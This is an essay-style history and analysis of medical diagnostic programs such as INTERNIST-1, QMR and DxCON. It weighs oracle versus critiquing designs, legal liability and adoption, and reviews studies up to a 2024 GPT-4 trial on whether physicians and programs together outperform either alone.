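Even if a program is more reliable on average, letting it decide every case may not be the best arrangement. Suppose that a physician and a program each diagnose the same 100 patients, with these invented results:

| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program right | 60 | 20 |
| Program wrong | 10 | 10 |

The program is right in 80 cases and the physician in 70. If the program decides every case, 80 patients get the right diagnosis. But a physician who reads the program's answer and always recognizes which of the two is right will reach 90. If x is the share of the 20 cases in which he rightly adopts the program's answer, and y is the share of the 10 cases in which he rightly keeps his own, then his total is at least as high as the program's when:

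60 + 20x + 10y ≥ 80, or 2x + y ≥ 2

A physician who never gives up a right answer (y = 1) must therefore accept the program's correction in at least half of the cases where he is wrong (x = 0.5). If he gets it right only half the time in both groups, his total is 75, and patients would be better off with the program alone. So even when the program is superior, the Standard View can serve patients better than Mazoué's proposal, but only if physicians are good at telling when to defer to the program. Trials have to establish whether they are.

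Even when a program is reliable on average, someone outside it also has to judge whether a particular patient belongs to the group in which it is reliable. MYCIN did well on meningitis, but a physician had to suspect meningitis before it made sense to consult the program. INTERNIST-1 lacked many diseases, so its user needed some idea of whether the patient's disease was in its knowledge base.

These arguments do not favor critiquing in particular. The Standard View rules out replacing the physician, but it allows him to ask an oracle for an opinion and then decide for himself. The developers of INTERNIST-1 could hold the Standard View and build an oracle without contradiction. Miller's defense of human diagnosis supports a different kind of program only if one adds that physicians use a program better when they bring their own ideas to it.

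### Several acceptable plans

The argument from legitimate variation is more specific to critiquing. It assumes that many patients have several acceptable treatments, and that a program should not push a physician from one to another without a reason. An oracle names only one treatment, so if four are equally good and physicians choose each equally often, its recommendation will differ from three-quarters of their plans. A critic that objects only to unacceptable plans would not object to any of the four.

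Perry Miller's group tested the limits of this approach with DxCON, a Yale program that critiques a physician's choice of X-rays and scans. *Optimizing Radiologic Workup* (Swett, Rothschild and colleagues, 1989) describes its use for obstructive jaundice, in which something blocks the flow of bile from the liver. Physicians had at least ten ways to image the liver and bile ducts. Some were cheap and safe, while others required passing a needle or an instrument into the body. The physician enters the patient's symptoms, earlier tests, and the test he wants to order next. DxCON comments on the choice, and the physician makes the final decision.

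Three of its critiques show different degrees of tolerance. In the first, a physician wants an ultrasound for a 74-year-old man with chills, dark urine and other signs of a blocked duct. DxCON agrees and gives reasons, including the low cost of ultrasound and its ability to show widened ducts and gallstones. The physician learns more from this agreement than he would from HyperCritic's silence, because he can see that the program has evaluated the test he chose.

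The second patient is a 74-year-old woman with severe abdominal pain. Her physician ordered a CT scan, which showed nothing unusual, and now wants an ultrasound. DxCON criticizes both decisions. It would have recommended ultrasound first because the woman is not obese, and its critique states that there is "no reason for a subsequent ultrasound" after a satisfactory CT scan. It suggests a HIDA scan instead, which follows a radioactive substance through the bile ducts and can detect a blockage even when the ducts have not widened, as happens in up to 10% of cases.

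For the third patient, an 87-year-old man, ultrasound had already shown a widened duct. His physicians then did a HIDA scan, which, according to DxCON's critique, could have added little if anything. They now want to inject dye into the ducts through an instrument passed down the throat, a procedure called ERCP. The critique describes an invasive test as appropriate. It also lists an alternative, in which the dye goes in through a needle in the liver, and notes that the best choice often depends on local skill and experience.

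The last comment shows the benefit claimed in the argument from variation. An oracle would have had to pick one of the two procedures, and might have picked the one that nobody at the patient's hospital does well. But the other comments show that a critic can object to more than risk. The ultrasound that the woman's physician ordered after her CT scan carries almost no risk, but DxCON objects to it as unnecessary because it could add no useful information after the CT scan.

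That is a preference about how to spend resources. Swett and colleagues openly attribute it to payment systems that were starting to penalize hospitals for unnecessary tests, and to their own wish for radiologists to take more control of the sequence of tests. A worried physician or patient might think a small chance of finding something justifies the cost of the scan. DxCON builds in one judgment about whether a scan is worth its cost and presents it alongside facts about what each scan can detect.

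The objection that critiquing systems also embody preferences is correct, and the Yale group accepted it. Swett and colleagues write that DxCON expresses a specific point of view, as a human consultant does, and that such programs would be of limited use if they "did not take a stand". They acknowledge that this is a problem when experts disagree. They had started a separate study of how common such disagreement was locally, and had developed an experimental program that could present more than one view where there were several main schools of thought.

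Disagreement also makes it hard to judge how well a critiquing system works. In *Confronting Subjective Criteria in the Evaluation of Computer-Based Critiquing Advice*, Rothschild, Miller and colleagues (1988) write that a system that responds to a plan with a prose discussion may be quite difficult to evaluate formally. Counting rejected comments doesn't separate the system's mistakes from differences in priorities. For example, a radiologist may reject DxCON's objection to an ultrasound after a CT scan because the program is wrong or because the radiologist cares less about cost.

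The best reply to the objection is that a critiquing system can make its built-in preferences visible. When DxCON lists low cost as a reason for starting with ultrasound, a physician who thinks cost is irrelevant in an emergency knows which part of the advice to ignore. An oracle that only printed "ultrasound" would have the same preference built in, but the physician couldn't see it. This reply works only if the program displays its reasons, and an oracle could display them too. MYCIN could already print the rules behind its advice.

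Critiquing still differs from the oracle model in giving the physician's choice the benefit of the doubt. The physician's plan stands unless the system identifies a good reason to object, whereas an oracle's user has to find a reason to depart from its recommendation. This deference is useful when plans differ because of training, equipment or the patient's wishes, but less so when they differ because of habit. Some physicians order a CT scan first because they always have, and a program that accepted every habit as legitimate variation would do little to help them or their patients.

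### Legal exposure

Perry Miller's legal claim became more definite in the 1989 paper on DxCON, of which he was a co-author. Swett and colleagues write that significant legal and regulatory problems arise when computers take a more active part in medical care, and that critiquing "may minimize these problems". Their reasoning has three parts:

1. The problems arise mainly when a program acts directly, or produces output that the physician cannot readily evaluate.
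2. A critique does neither, because it gives explanations in the way a medical textbook does.
3. The physician can therefore make an informed decision, and the decision is his own.

Under negligence law, a patient has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Courts compare a physician's care with what competent colleagues would have done. Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product may have to pay even if it was careful. Medical programs had features of both a product and a professional service, and there were no settled standards for them. Legal writers expected courts to apply negligence in most cases and to work out the details one lawsuit at a time.

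The comparison with a textbook helps developers most. A textbook's author is far from the patient, and the physician who reads the book decides how to use it. If courts saw a critique the same way, a patient harmed by bad advice would mainly have a claim against the physician, because the physician remained clearly in charge. This may be a fair way to divide the risk, but critiquing could then reduce developers' legal problems without reducing those of the physicians who use their programs.

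The comparison with a textbook is also imperfect, because a textbook describes obstructive jaundice in general, while DxCON assesses whether a particular woman should have had a particular scan. Swett and colleagues present this as an advantage over printed decision trees, which the physician has to apply to the patient. The more closely the advice fits the patient, the more it resembles a consultant's opinion rather than a textbook.

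A physician may not be able to evaluate a critique easily, either. An anesthetist can check whether a patient has asthma, but not how ATTENDING's builders weighed the risk of a tightened airway against the risk of low blood pressure, because the program gives no figures. The user of an oracle that explains itself has the same problem.

The main objection is that a critique could be used against the physician who received it. Suppose DxCON comments that an ERCP is not indicated, the physician goes ahead, and the patient develops pancreatitis, a known complication. The patient's lawyer can show the court a document, written before the procedure, that named this patient and explained why the procedure should not be done. An oracle's recommendation of a different test would also be awkward for the physician, but a critique is worse because it addresses his own decision, and he can hardly claim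 that he didn't know of the objection.

A physician who leaves a critiquing program switched off might not be safer from liability. Hafner, Filipowicz and Whitely (1989), in *Computers in medicine*, warn that as computers become common, a physician who fails to use an information system may be seen as violating professional custom and held liable. They add that this could happen even before a technology is widespread, if the physician had access to it and it reduces the risk to patients. Their warning is not specifically about critiquing systems, but it could easily apply to a program that catches dangerous plans.

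The table lists arguments a patient's lawyer could make after an injury in each situation. It does not show how courts have ruled.

| What the physician did | What the lawyer could argue |
|---|---|
| Followed a critique that was wrong | He gave up a sound plan without checking the program's reasons |
| Ignored a critique that was right | He had a specific warning and did nothing about it |
| Did not consult an available program | A competent colleague would have used it and avoided the injury |

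In the second situation, the physician can defend himself if he had a good reason for ignoring the critique and wrote it down. An anesthetist who notes that he examined the patient and found the blood volume normal has shown that he considered the risk of low blood pressure. Such a note could be better evidence of care than no discussion at all. Critiquing makes the note fairly easy to write because the physician only has to answer the program's specific objection. If the program had simply recommended ketamine, he would have had to defend his whole choice.

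No one knew how a court would weigh all this. Perry Miller, Swett and Hafner each qualified their predictions with "may". There was also little clinical use that could have led to lawsuits. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reported that few if any programs had an active role as consultants to physicians. Developers therefore had some reason, from the legal argument, to hope that critiquing would be safer for them, but physicians had no assurance either way.

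The fear of a lawsuit could still change how physicians respond to a critic. If a note defending a decision takes two minutes and the program makes ten comments a day, a physician has to spend twenty minutes a day writing notes. Changing the order is quicker, so he might give up a plan he considers equally good, or slightly better, to avoid leaving an unanswered objection in the record. The critic would then be an oracle in practice, because its comments would decide the treatment even though he formally had the final say.

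A later form of critiquing would make this more likely. Swett and colleagues considered it a drawback that DxCON helped only physicians who knew they needed help and asked for it. They suggested building such a program into the hospital's computer system, where it could monitor requests for scans and offer advice only when a request seemed unexpected. The program would then reach physicians who are wrong without suspecting it, whose patients need it most. The hospital could also keep a list of every order the program had flagged, including orders from physicians who had never asked for advice.

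## The practical argument and the 1990 announcement

The ethical and legal arguments are about physicians who use a program, but in 1990 few physicians used the large diagnostic programs. Randolph Miller and Fred Masarie tried to explain why in the two-page paper that announced the demise of the oracle model. They recalled that the 1970s enthusiasm for artificial intelligence in medicine had since cooled, and wrote that the techniques were valuable as components but had not found wide application. They believed that early developers' choice of an ambitious model of diagnostic support had "contributed to" the programs' lack of acceptance.

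The title makes a stronger claim than the paper does. "Contributed to" leaves room for other causes, and the paper presents even this as a belief. Its evidence is the authors' own change of mind over a decade, as Quick Medical Reference (QMR) replaced INTERNIST-1. Randolph Miller had worked on INTERNIST-1 since 1973. Masarie, who had spent two years training as a surgeon, joined soon after work on QMR began and by 1986 was an equal partner in writing its code. The paper therefore has some value as testimony from people who knew the program well, but it is much weaker evidence about why physicians elsewhere did not use such programs.

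### From a better consultant to a set of tools

In his history of the project, Randolph Miller traces his rejection of the oracle model to a paper he published in 1984. That paper named four problems facing developers of every diagnostic consultant program: designing an efficient way for people to use it, completing its medical knowledge, moving from simple rules of thumb to more complex reasoning, and finding a way to validate it for clinical use. Only the first concerns the physician's part in the session. The paper also estimated that CADUCEUS, the planned successor to INTERNIST-1, would be ready for general release in five to ten years. So in 1984 Miller still expected a stronger consultant program to replace the weaker one.

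For a time the Pittsburgh group pursued both ideas. A Grantome abstract for Randolph Miller's work lists among its aims an electronic textbook of medicine and a new diagnostic consultant program that would correct the known faults of INTERNIST-1. The CADUCEUS project had similar doubts about how to divide the work. Its Grantome abstract describes plans to explore "various modes of cooperative human/machine problem solving" before any formal test of accuracy.

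QMR grew out of one of Randolph Miller's early jobs, which was to print the whole knowledge base every month for Jack Myers, the physician whose reasoning INTERNIST-1 was meant to capture. Each printout ran to several hundred pages. When the IBM personal computer came out, Miller copied the files from Stanford to his own machine and wrote programs that let Myers sort the contents on a screen. He added diagnostic functions on a faster model, and the programs became QMR. By then the group regarded the knowledge base as the project's most valuable product. CADUCEUS would have required rewriting it, which Myers had no time to do, but QMR could use it unchanged.

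### The case against the full consultation

The argument for giving up the oracle model has four premises. The first three come from Randolph Miller's history, and the fourth from Shortliffe, who summarized the 1990 paper a year after it appeared.

1. A full INTERNIST-1 consultation typically took 60 to 90 minutes.
2. Only people with an account on SUMEX-AIM, a computer facility at Stanford, could run a case directly, and getting an account required the support of a federal research grant.
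3. Few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when they face a hard case.
4. The oracle model made poor use of physicians' skill as observers and did not let them choose how to apply the program's knowledge to the case.

The conclusion is that a program should give physicians quick help with the part of a case that troubles them, and let them decide which help they want.

The first two premises would have ruled out routine use of any program. A critiquing system that needed an hour and a research account would have had no more users than INTERNIST-1. Cheaper and faster computers were going to solve part of the problem without any change of model, but not all of it, because the physician spent the 60 to 90 minutes translating the patient's findings into the program's vocabulary and typing them in, as well as waiting.

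The third premise, however, is relevant to the design. Suppose a physician already suspects systemic lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the patient's own tissues, and wants to know which signs on examination would best confirm it. INTERNIST-1 held the relevant facts, but to get them he would have had to enter the whole case and go through an analysis of all the patient's problems. Most of that work would have repeated what he could do himself.

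Myers, however, had a different shortage in mind when he began the project. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, he recalls observing as chairman of medicine that internal medicine had grown too large for one person to know, and that busy practitioners often failed to consider the right diagnosis even when they had all the facts they needed about a patient, particularly when the disease was unusual.

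A physician in that position has kept nearly all his diagnostic ability, so he fits the third premise. But he can't look up a disease he hasn't thought of or submit it for criticism, so he needs a program to suggest it. The premise therefore supports shorter, more selective help, but it doesn't establish whether the physician or the program should name the disease first.

The fourth premise is closest to Perry Miller's reasons for critiquing. INTERNIST-1 could not use much of what a physician notices at the bedside. A physician who controls the session can at least decide which findings deserve attention and which of the program's suggestions to drop, though this doesn't give the program his observations. QMR still had no satisfactory way to represent the course of an illness, as Myers admits, so the physician had to reason about that himself.

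### QMR as an electronic textbook

*The INTERNIST-1/QUICK MEDICAL REFERENCE Project* (Miller, McNeil and colleagues, 1986) describes a single knowledge base of 570 diseases that served both QMR and its predecessor, INTERNIST-1. QMR offered it at three levels: as a textbook, as a tool for trying out small combinations of findings and diseases, and as a full consultant like INTERNIST-1.

At the textbook level, the program displayed part of the knowledge base within seconds, sorted to fit the physician's question. A physician could look up the most common findings in a disease, the findings that point to it most strongly, the diseases that predispose a patient to a heart attack, or the diseases that most resemble acute gout.

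These lists required little that was new, because QMR could sort findings by the frequencies and evoking strengths that INTERNIST-1 had used for scoring, and leave the physician to interpret the result. The choice of measure can change the order considerably. In the profile of alcoholic hepatitis, fever and loss of appetite are near the top when findings are sorted by frequency. They fall to the bottom when the list is sorted by evoking strength, or how strongly each finding suggests the disease, while tenderness over the liver and spider-shaped blood vessels in the skin move up.

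Entering terms also became easier. INTERNIST-1 users had to type ABDOMEN PAIN RIGHT UPPER QUADRANT exactly to record pain under the right ribs, while QMR recognized the abbreviation PAI ABD RUQ.

### Four findings and 135 possibilities

The middle level combined entries from the knowledge base. Its Relationships function took a few findings that concerned the physician and looked for the disease, or the set of closely related diseases, that fitted them best. Randolph Miller gives an example with four findings:

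- fever
- a heart murmur at the left edge of the breastbone
- a slightly enlarged spleen
- a hematocrit (the percentage of the blood made up of red cells) below 35, which indicates anemia

QMR quickly produced a ranked list of 135 possibilities. The first was subacute bacterial endocarditis, a slowly developing infection of the heart's lining and valves, which can cause all four findings. The list also included acute lymphocytic leukemia, and rheumatoid arthritis complicated by both Felty's syndrome, which would account for the enlarged spleen, and the anemia of chronic disease, which would account for the low hematocrit. A program that considered only one disease at a time might have ranked rheumatoid arthritis far lower, because without these complications it would match the findings much less well.

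Considering combinations of diseases could easily have made the program slow, because 500 diseases form 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs. But the 1982 knowledge base contained only about 2,600 links between diseases, so a search restricted to linked pairs covers only about 2% of the total. The restriction also makes medical sense, since a disease and its complication are usually a more likely explanation than two unrelated diseases that begin together.

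The list works as a reminder, since nobody can investigate 135 possibilities in one patient. A physician who had been thinking about leukemia sees endocarditis at the top and remembers to order blood cultures. If the list seems too broad, he can add a finding and run the program again. Myers had wanted this help for practitioners who know the facts but miss the diagnosis.

Like other ranked lists, this one is a mild form of oracle, but it can work from much less input than an INTERNIST-1 session. In the session printed in 1982, the user entered 65 findings before the program asked its first question. A QMR user could enter four and get a useful result, although with so little information the program could only suggest diseases, not settle on one.

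Another function at this level started from an established diagnosis and looked for its complications. When the physician entered diabetes mellitus, the program went through the linked diseases and listed findings to check. These included changes at the back of the eye, protein in the urine and signs of coronary artery disease, which the knowledge base stored in separate profiles. QMR could also invent fairly realistic patients for students to diagnose.

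### Criticizing a proposed diagnosis

The function closest to a critiquing system also belonged to this level. The physician entered the case and a diagnosis, and QMR compared the two. It returned three ranked lists: the patient's findings that the diagnosis explained, findings expected with the diagnosis but absent in the patient, and findings not yet mentioned that would be good to check next as a step towards confirming it.

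The man with jaundice and a friction rub, whose case illustrated INTERNIST-1's scoring, can also illustrate this. His physician proposes alcoholic hepatitis. Based on the published profile of that disease, the lists would include roughly the following.

| List | Findings |
|---|---|
| Present and explained | Recent drinking, tenderness over the liver, raised liver enzyme, jaundice, fever |
| Expected but absent | Recent vomiting |
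| Not yet mentioned, worth checking | Bilirubin in the urine, spider-shaped blood vessels in the skin, a biopsy for white blood cells and Mallory bodies |

From these lists the physician can judge, for instance, that the absence of vomiting hardly matters in a man who has barely eaten.

The friction rub, however, appears in none of the three lists. The disease doesn't explain it, so it doesn't belong in the first, and it is present and already reported, so it doesn't belong in the other two. INTERNIST-1 subtracted points for unexplained findings, but Miller describes no list for them in QMR's critique. The third list also suggests tests that would confirm the physician's idea. If he has settled on the wrong disease, the second list may warn him, but the function as described helps him support his diagnosis more than it helps him find the error in it.

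The function is an analytic critic because it does not work out its own diagnosis. It therefore has the weakness of analytic critics in diagnosis, which is that even the correct diagnosis may not fit the findings perfectly. A physician can work around this by entering a second disease and comparing the lists. ATTENDING would have suggested an alternative without the anesthetist having to think of one.

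### Control as the remedy

Randolph Miller's remedy for the oracle model was broader than Perry Miller's and less strict. ATTENDING required a plan from the physician before it commented, whereas QMR let the physician choose how to proceed and never required a hypothesis. The physician could propose a diagnosis for the program to criticize, ask for its suggestions before forming a view, or just look up a disease.

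Physicians could still use QMR as an oracle, because its third level was a full consultation. The demise of the Greek oracle model at Pittsburgh therefore meant that they no longer had to go through the full consultation to reach the program's knowledge.

This freedom weakens one of the arguments for critiquing. If seeing the program's answer first makes a physician less likely to think for himself, user control does not prevent this, because he can ask for the answer first. Randolph Miller instead relies on the physician's competence. His first principle for evaluating such programs is that clinicians, not the programs or their evaluators, discover and try to solve diagnostic problems. He calls the intelligent user the most important component of computer-assisted diagnosis. Whether that trust is justified depends on how physicians behave when they use such a program.

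The principle implies that testing a program on written cases can't settle its value. Miller calls such tests in vitro, by analogy with experiments in glassware. He asks that maturing programs be studied in vivo, with clinicians using them during real care under suitable safeguards. Bankowitz, Miller and colleagues took a step toward such studies in 1989 with a prospective evaluation of a prototype diagnostic consultation service and a second paper on how the service affected residents' diagnostic strategy.

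In a consultation service, staff who know QMR well can choose the functions and translate the case into its vocabulary, so the physician with the problem doesn't have to learn the program or enter the case. Success in such a service would show that QMR's knowledge can help with real patients, but not that a practitioner using the program alone would find it worth the trouble.

### Was the oracle model to blame?

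INTERNIST-1 is a poor example of a program that physicians refused to accept. Miller and colleagues had themselves judged it too unreliable for clinical use, and almost no physicians had access to it. Finding out whether the oracle model discouraged physicians from using programs requires looking at more of them, including some that gave up the model and some that kept it and succeeded.

| Program | Role of the program | Use in patient care | How the findings got in |
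|---|---|---|---|
| INTERNIST-1 | Oracle | None in routine care | Physician typed them in a fixed vocabulary |
| MYCIN | Oracle | None in routine care | Physician answered a long series of questions |
| De Dombal's program for abdominal pain | Oracle | A trial in eight British centres | Staff filled in a form, and assistants often ran the computer |
| Automatic electrocardiogram reading | Oracle for the tracing | Widespread | The machine measured them |
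| ATTENDING | Critic | None by 1988 | Anesthetist entered the patient and the plan |
| QMR | Tools chosen by the user | On sale in the 1990s, later withdrawn | Physician typed them, with abbreviations |

In this group, use follows the amount of typing a program required (last column) more closely than whether it was an oracle or a critic (second column). The oracle that spread furthest needed no typing, and a critic that needed a lot of typing stayed a prototype. The programs are few and differ in many ways, so the comparison can't prove a cause.

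Data entry is thus a serious rival explanation, because it took time and introduced errors. When different people entered the same printed case histories into QMR, their entries differed, more for negative findings than for positive ones. Entering "no fever" gives the program evidence against some diseases, which it lacks if another physician reading the same history leaves that finding out.

The problem remained in 2025, when *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* tested a diagnostic expert system both with all the findings in a case and with only the relevant ones. Physicians using the program at the time picked out the relevant findings. Entering everything simulated a future version that would draw its data automatically from electronic records.

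That points to a second explanation, the lack of electronic patient records. When Randolph Miller reviewed the field in 1994, he thought the prospects for large diagnostic systems were better than ever because of the enthusiasm for electronic records in hospitals, companies and primary care. Better records would have done little to help if the main obstacle had been the role that developers gave the physician. Electronic records are not a complete answer, though, because HyperCritic read its information from them and still missed many comments, partly because the physicians had not recorded enough.

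Miller and Masarie have a good reply to both explanations. The oracle model is one reason data entry was so burdensome. A program that does all the reasoning needs all the findings, because whatever the physician leaves out cannot affect the answer. A physician who does most of the reasoning himself can enter only the few findings that puzzle him. On this view, the 1990 paper was right to look for a smaller role for the program. The reply works less well for critiquing, since ATTENDING left more of the reasoning to the physician but required more typing.

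A third possible explanation is that the programs fit clinical needs poorly. Shortliffe and Clancey had already complained that developers seldom showed that physicians needed their programs. In its general form, this explanation overlaps with the 1990 paper's argument, which is in effect that INTERNIST-1 answered a request few physicians make. But it also covers programs that the user steers, which can still miss what physicians want, for example if the tools concern rare diseases and physicians' daily trouble is finding old laboratory results.

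The Pittsburgh group saw such a mismatch firsthand. Before QMR went on sale, they gave free copies to physicians who registered for a tutorial at the annual meeting of the American College of Physicians. Miller recalls that the physicians imagined functions QMR lacked and had not thought of some that it had.

Money also explains part of the outcome. By 2010 about 50 person-years of work had gone into the knowledge base, and it needed continual revision. Research funders stop paying when a project becomes maintenance, so a program can disappear even if its users like it. Miller sees three ways for a program to survive after that: a home institution that finds it useful enough to support, an open-source release that earns small maintenance fees, or a commercial license.

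### What happened to QMR

QMR took the third way. Masarie left the university in 1990 to form a company that marketed it, and First Databank, a subsidiary of the Hearst Corporation, bought the company a year or two later. *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) tested QMR alongside three other programs for internal medicine.

In the year of the announcement, one of its two authors went into business selling the replacement. Randolph Miller later received royalties from QMR and gave most of them to charity. These financial interests are relevant because the paper is short and argues from its authors' experience. They don't undermine the facts about INTERNIST-1, and Shortliffe, who developed MYCIN, also accepted the argument.

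QMR's sales provide a rough test of the practical argument. The program ran on an ordinary personal computer, answered many questions within seconds and let the physician choose what to ask, which removed most of the practical objections. If those objections had been the main reason physicians did without diagnostic programs, QMR should have found a lasting market. Sales eventually faltered, and by 2010 the program was no longer on the market.

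Randolph Miller hypothesizes that training explains this. At the College's meetings, the tutorial took three half-days. The team found that even very capable physicians could not and would not use QMR productively after an hour's lecture and demonstration. They had to work at the keyboard on problems that mattered to them, with an experienced user beside them. He thinks the company's customers did not get enough of this training to keep using the program.

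His explanation is plausible, and it reveals a drawback of the remedy. INTERNIST-1 was slow and rigid, but once users had entered the opening findings, it led them from question to question, so they did not need to know what it could do. QMR users had to know that a function for criticizing a diagnosis existed, recognize a case in which it would help, and remember how to call it up, perhaps weeks after they had last used it. Physicians who seldom meet a baffling case get little practice, so the occasional users for whom QMR was supposed to be quick were the most likely to forget how it worked.

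But Miller gives no figures for how many trained and untrained buyers stopped using QMR, and the other explanations fit its decline as well. The physician still had to translate each case into the program's terms, usually from a paper chart, and someone had to pay for keeping the profiles up to date. Some buyers may also have found that the advice seldom changed what they did, in which case they did not need the program, however well they were trained.

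## Whether physician and program together do better than either alone

Even a buyer who had mastered QMR had a reason to keep using it only if it improved his diagnoses. Researchers can test this by comparing a physician who has a program with one who does not, or with the program running on its own. The two comparisons test different claims:

1. Physician and program together do better than the physician alone.
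2. Physician and program together do better than the program alone.

A hospital that already employs physicians and is considering buying a program needs to know whether physicians do better with the program than without it. The case against the oracle model, where it rests on accuracy, requires that physician and program together do better than the program alone. A physician who accepts every answer from an oracle will be right exactly as often as the oracle. Anyone who thinks patients are worse off for this has to show that the physician's own reasoning would make the final diagnosis right more often.

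In the earlier invented example, the program is right in 80 of 100 cases and the physician alone is right in 70. The physician now sees the program's answer to each case and can override it. He rightly overrides 6 of its 20 errors and wrongly overrides 10 of its 80 correct answers.

| | Program right (80 cases) | Program wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician rightly accepts or rightly overrides | 70 | 6 |
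| Final diagnosis wrong | 10 | 14 |

Together, the physician and the program are right in 76 cases, six more than the physician alone but four fewer than the program alone. The physician caught almost a third of the program's errors (6 of 20) and rejected only an eighth of its correct answers (10 of 80), but because the program was right so much more often than it was wrong, his mistaken rejections outnumbered his corrections.

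If p is the program's accuracy, r the share of its errors that the physician corrects, and w the share of its correct answers that he wrongly rejects, then the pair beats the program when:

p − wp + r(1 − p) > p, or r / w > p / (1 − p)

If the program is right 80% of the time, the physician improves on it only if he corrects its errors at more than four times the rate at which he rejects its correct answers. The physician in the example has a ratio of 0.3 / 0.125, or 2.4. That would have been enough with INTERNIST-1, which found 58% of the diagnoses in its 1982 test, because the required ratio there is about 1.4. He would have raised the 58% to about 63%. With a program that is right 95% of the time, the required ratio is 19, and he would lower the result to about 85%. The second claim therefore gets harder to satisfy as programs improve, even if physicians' skill stays the same.

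But counting cases gives every error equal weight. If the six errors he caught were missed cases of bacterial meningitis, and the ten he introduced were confusions between two mild viral infections, patients would be better off with him despite fewer correct diagnoses.

### Friedman's theorem

Friedman (2009), in *A “Fundamental Theorem” of Biomedical Informatics*, proposed that a person working in partnership with an information resource is "better" than the same person unassisted. The theorem was meant to clarify what belongs to biomedical informatics, the study of how people use information and computers in medicine and biology. It does not compare the partnership with the resource alone.

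*Enhancing Friedman's “Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics”* (Hunter, 2010) briefly lists Friedman's three corollaries to the theorem: informatics is more about people than about technology, the resource must contain something the person does not already know, and whether the theorem holds depends on an interaction between the person and the resource. The last corollary limits the theorem, because it allows for pairs that do no better than the person alone. It also means that a program's score when tested alone is a poor guide to how much it will help.

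Maojo and Kulikowski (2013), in *Note on Friedman's 'what informatics is and isn't'*, object that this is a hypothesis and not a theorem, since nobody can deduce, demonstrate or falsify it. They also argue that computers built on poor models of people's work often make performance worse. The two objections are in tension, because a good example of a computer worsening performance would falsify the theorem if it were meant to hold everywhere. Maojo and Kulikowski probably mean that "better" is vague enough for a defender to explain away any example. The claim becomes testable once someone specifies a program, a group of physicians and a measure of success.

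A later version added the second claim. *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era* (Payne, Chen and Longhurst, 2026) proposes that a health system which learns from its own data and continuously optimizes the collaboration between people and AI will "outperform humans or AI alone". It is a viewpoint article and analyzes no data. The word "optimizes" also makes the claim hard to refute, since any hospital where the AI does better alone can be described as not yet having optimized the collaboration. One of the three, Jonathan Chen, had co-written the report of a 2024 trial in which a program alone scored well above the physicians using it.

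*A New Informatics Geography* (2016) takes the more cautious view that the answer depends on the task. People do some tasks better, computers do others better, neither does well on some, and on others a partnership gives the best results. If that is right, diagnosis from a written summary might be best left to the computer, and taking a history from a frightened patient to the physician. Researchers would then have to find out by experiment which tasks belong in each group.

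### Two tests from the 1990s

Berner and colleagues tested four programs (Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR) without physicians. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases based on real patients, and the cases were entered into each program in that program's own vocabulary. The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71%, and no program was best on every measure.

On average, only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses on the programs' lists were relevant, so a list of 20 would have had about four to seven worth considering. The programs missed more than half of the diagnoses that the experts had thought reasonable. But each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of and then accepted as relevant. *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Kassirer, 1994), an editorial in the same issue of the *New England Journal of Medicine*,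 gave computer diagnosis a C.

Berner and colleagues concluded that the programs should be used by physicians who can pick out the relevant information and ignore the rest. In the formula's terms, they were counting on physicians with a high r and a low w. Their test had no physician users, so it could not show whether such physicians were common.

In the next large study, participants used the programs themselves. Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, recruited 216 people at three American universities that had developed neither Iliad nor QMR. A third were faculty members in internal medicine, a third senior residents and a third final-year medical students. After training on one of the two programs, each participant worked through nine of 36 difficult cases based on real patients. For each case, they wrote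 a ranked list of diagnoses before consulting the program and a second list afterward.

The correct diagnosis was on 39.5% of the lists before the consultation and on 45.4% after it. This modest net gain combines 232 cases in which the correct diagnosis appeared only after the consultation with 117 in which the user had it at first and then dropped it. After consulting the programs, users corrected about 20% of the cases they had got wrong and lost the correct diagnosis in about 15% of the cases they had got right. The average user was evidently much worse at telling good advice from bad than Berner and colleagues had hoped.

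The study supports the first claim, but some of the 232 gains may have come from extra time to think, because everyone worked without the program first and no control group reviewed the cases a second time without it. But students gained more than residents and faculty, and QMR helped more than Iliad, although it covered fewer diseases (623 against 920). A second look alone would not easily explain the difference between the programs.

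Friedman and colleagues do not report how the programs would have scored without their users, so their study provides no evidence on whether physician and program together do better than the program alone. Comparing the 45.4% with the 52% to 71% from 1994 gives very little evidence that users held the programs back, because the cases, program versions and measures all differed.

### Fifty physicians with GPT-4

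Testing the second claim requires the program's own score on the same cases. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports such a score for GPT-4, which physicians used through the chatbot ChatGPT. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write a reply to whatever a user types. OpenAI has since replaced it several times.

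The trial took place in late 2023 with 26 attending physicians and 24 residents, mostly in internal medicine. Half, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The other half had only the usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference work UpToDate. Everyone had an hour to work on up to six cases.

The cases came from the 105 that Berner and colleagues had used thirty years earlier. Nobody had published them, so Goh and colleagues could be confident that GPT-4 had not been trained on them. They updated the laboratory values and replaced a few giveaway terms with plain descriptions, such as "purple, red, lacy rash" for "livedo reticularis".

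For each case, the physician filled in a grid with three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored every part without knowing which group the answer came from. The researchers also gave the six cases to GPT-4 themselves, three times, and mixed its answers in with the physicians'.

| Group | Median score per case |
|---|---|
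| Physicians with usual resources | 74% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 and usual resources | 76% |
| GPT-4, prompted by the researchers | 92% |

After adjustment, the physicians assisted by GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The trial therefore did not confirm the first claim, but a gain of several points remains possible. The assisted physicians' odds of a correct final diagnosis were 1.4 times those of the control group, but this interval (0.7 to 2.8) also includes no benefit.

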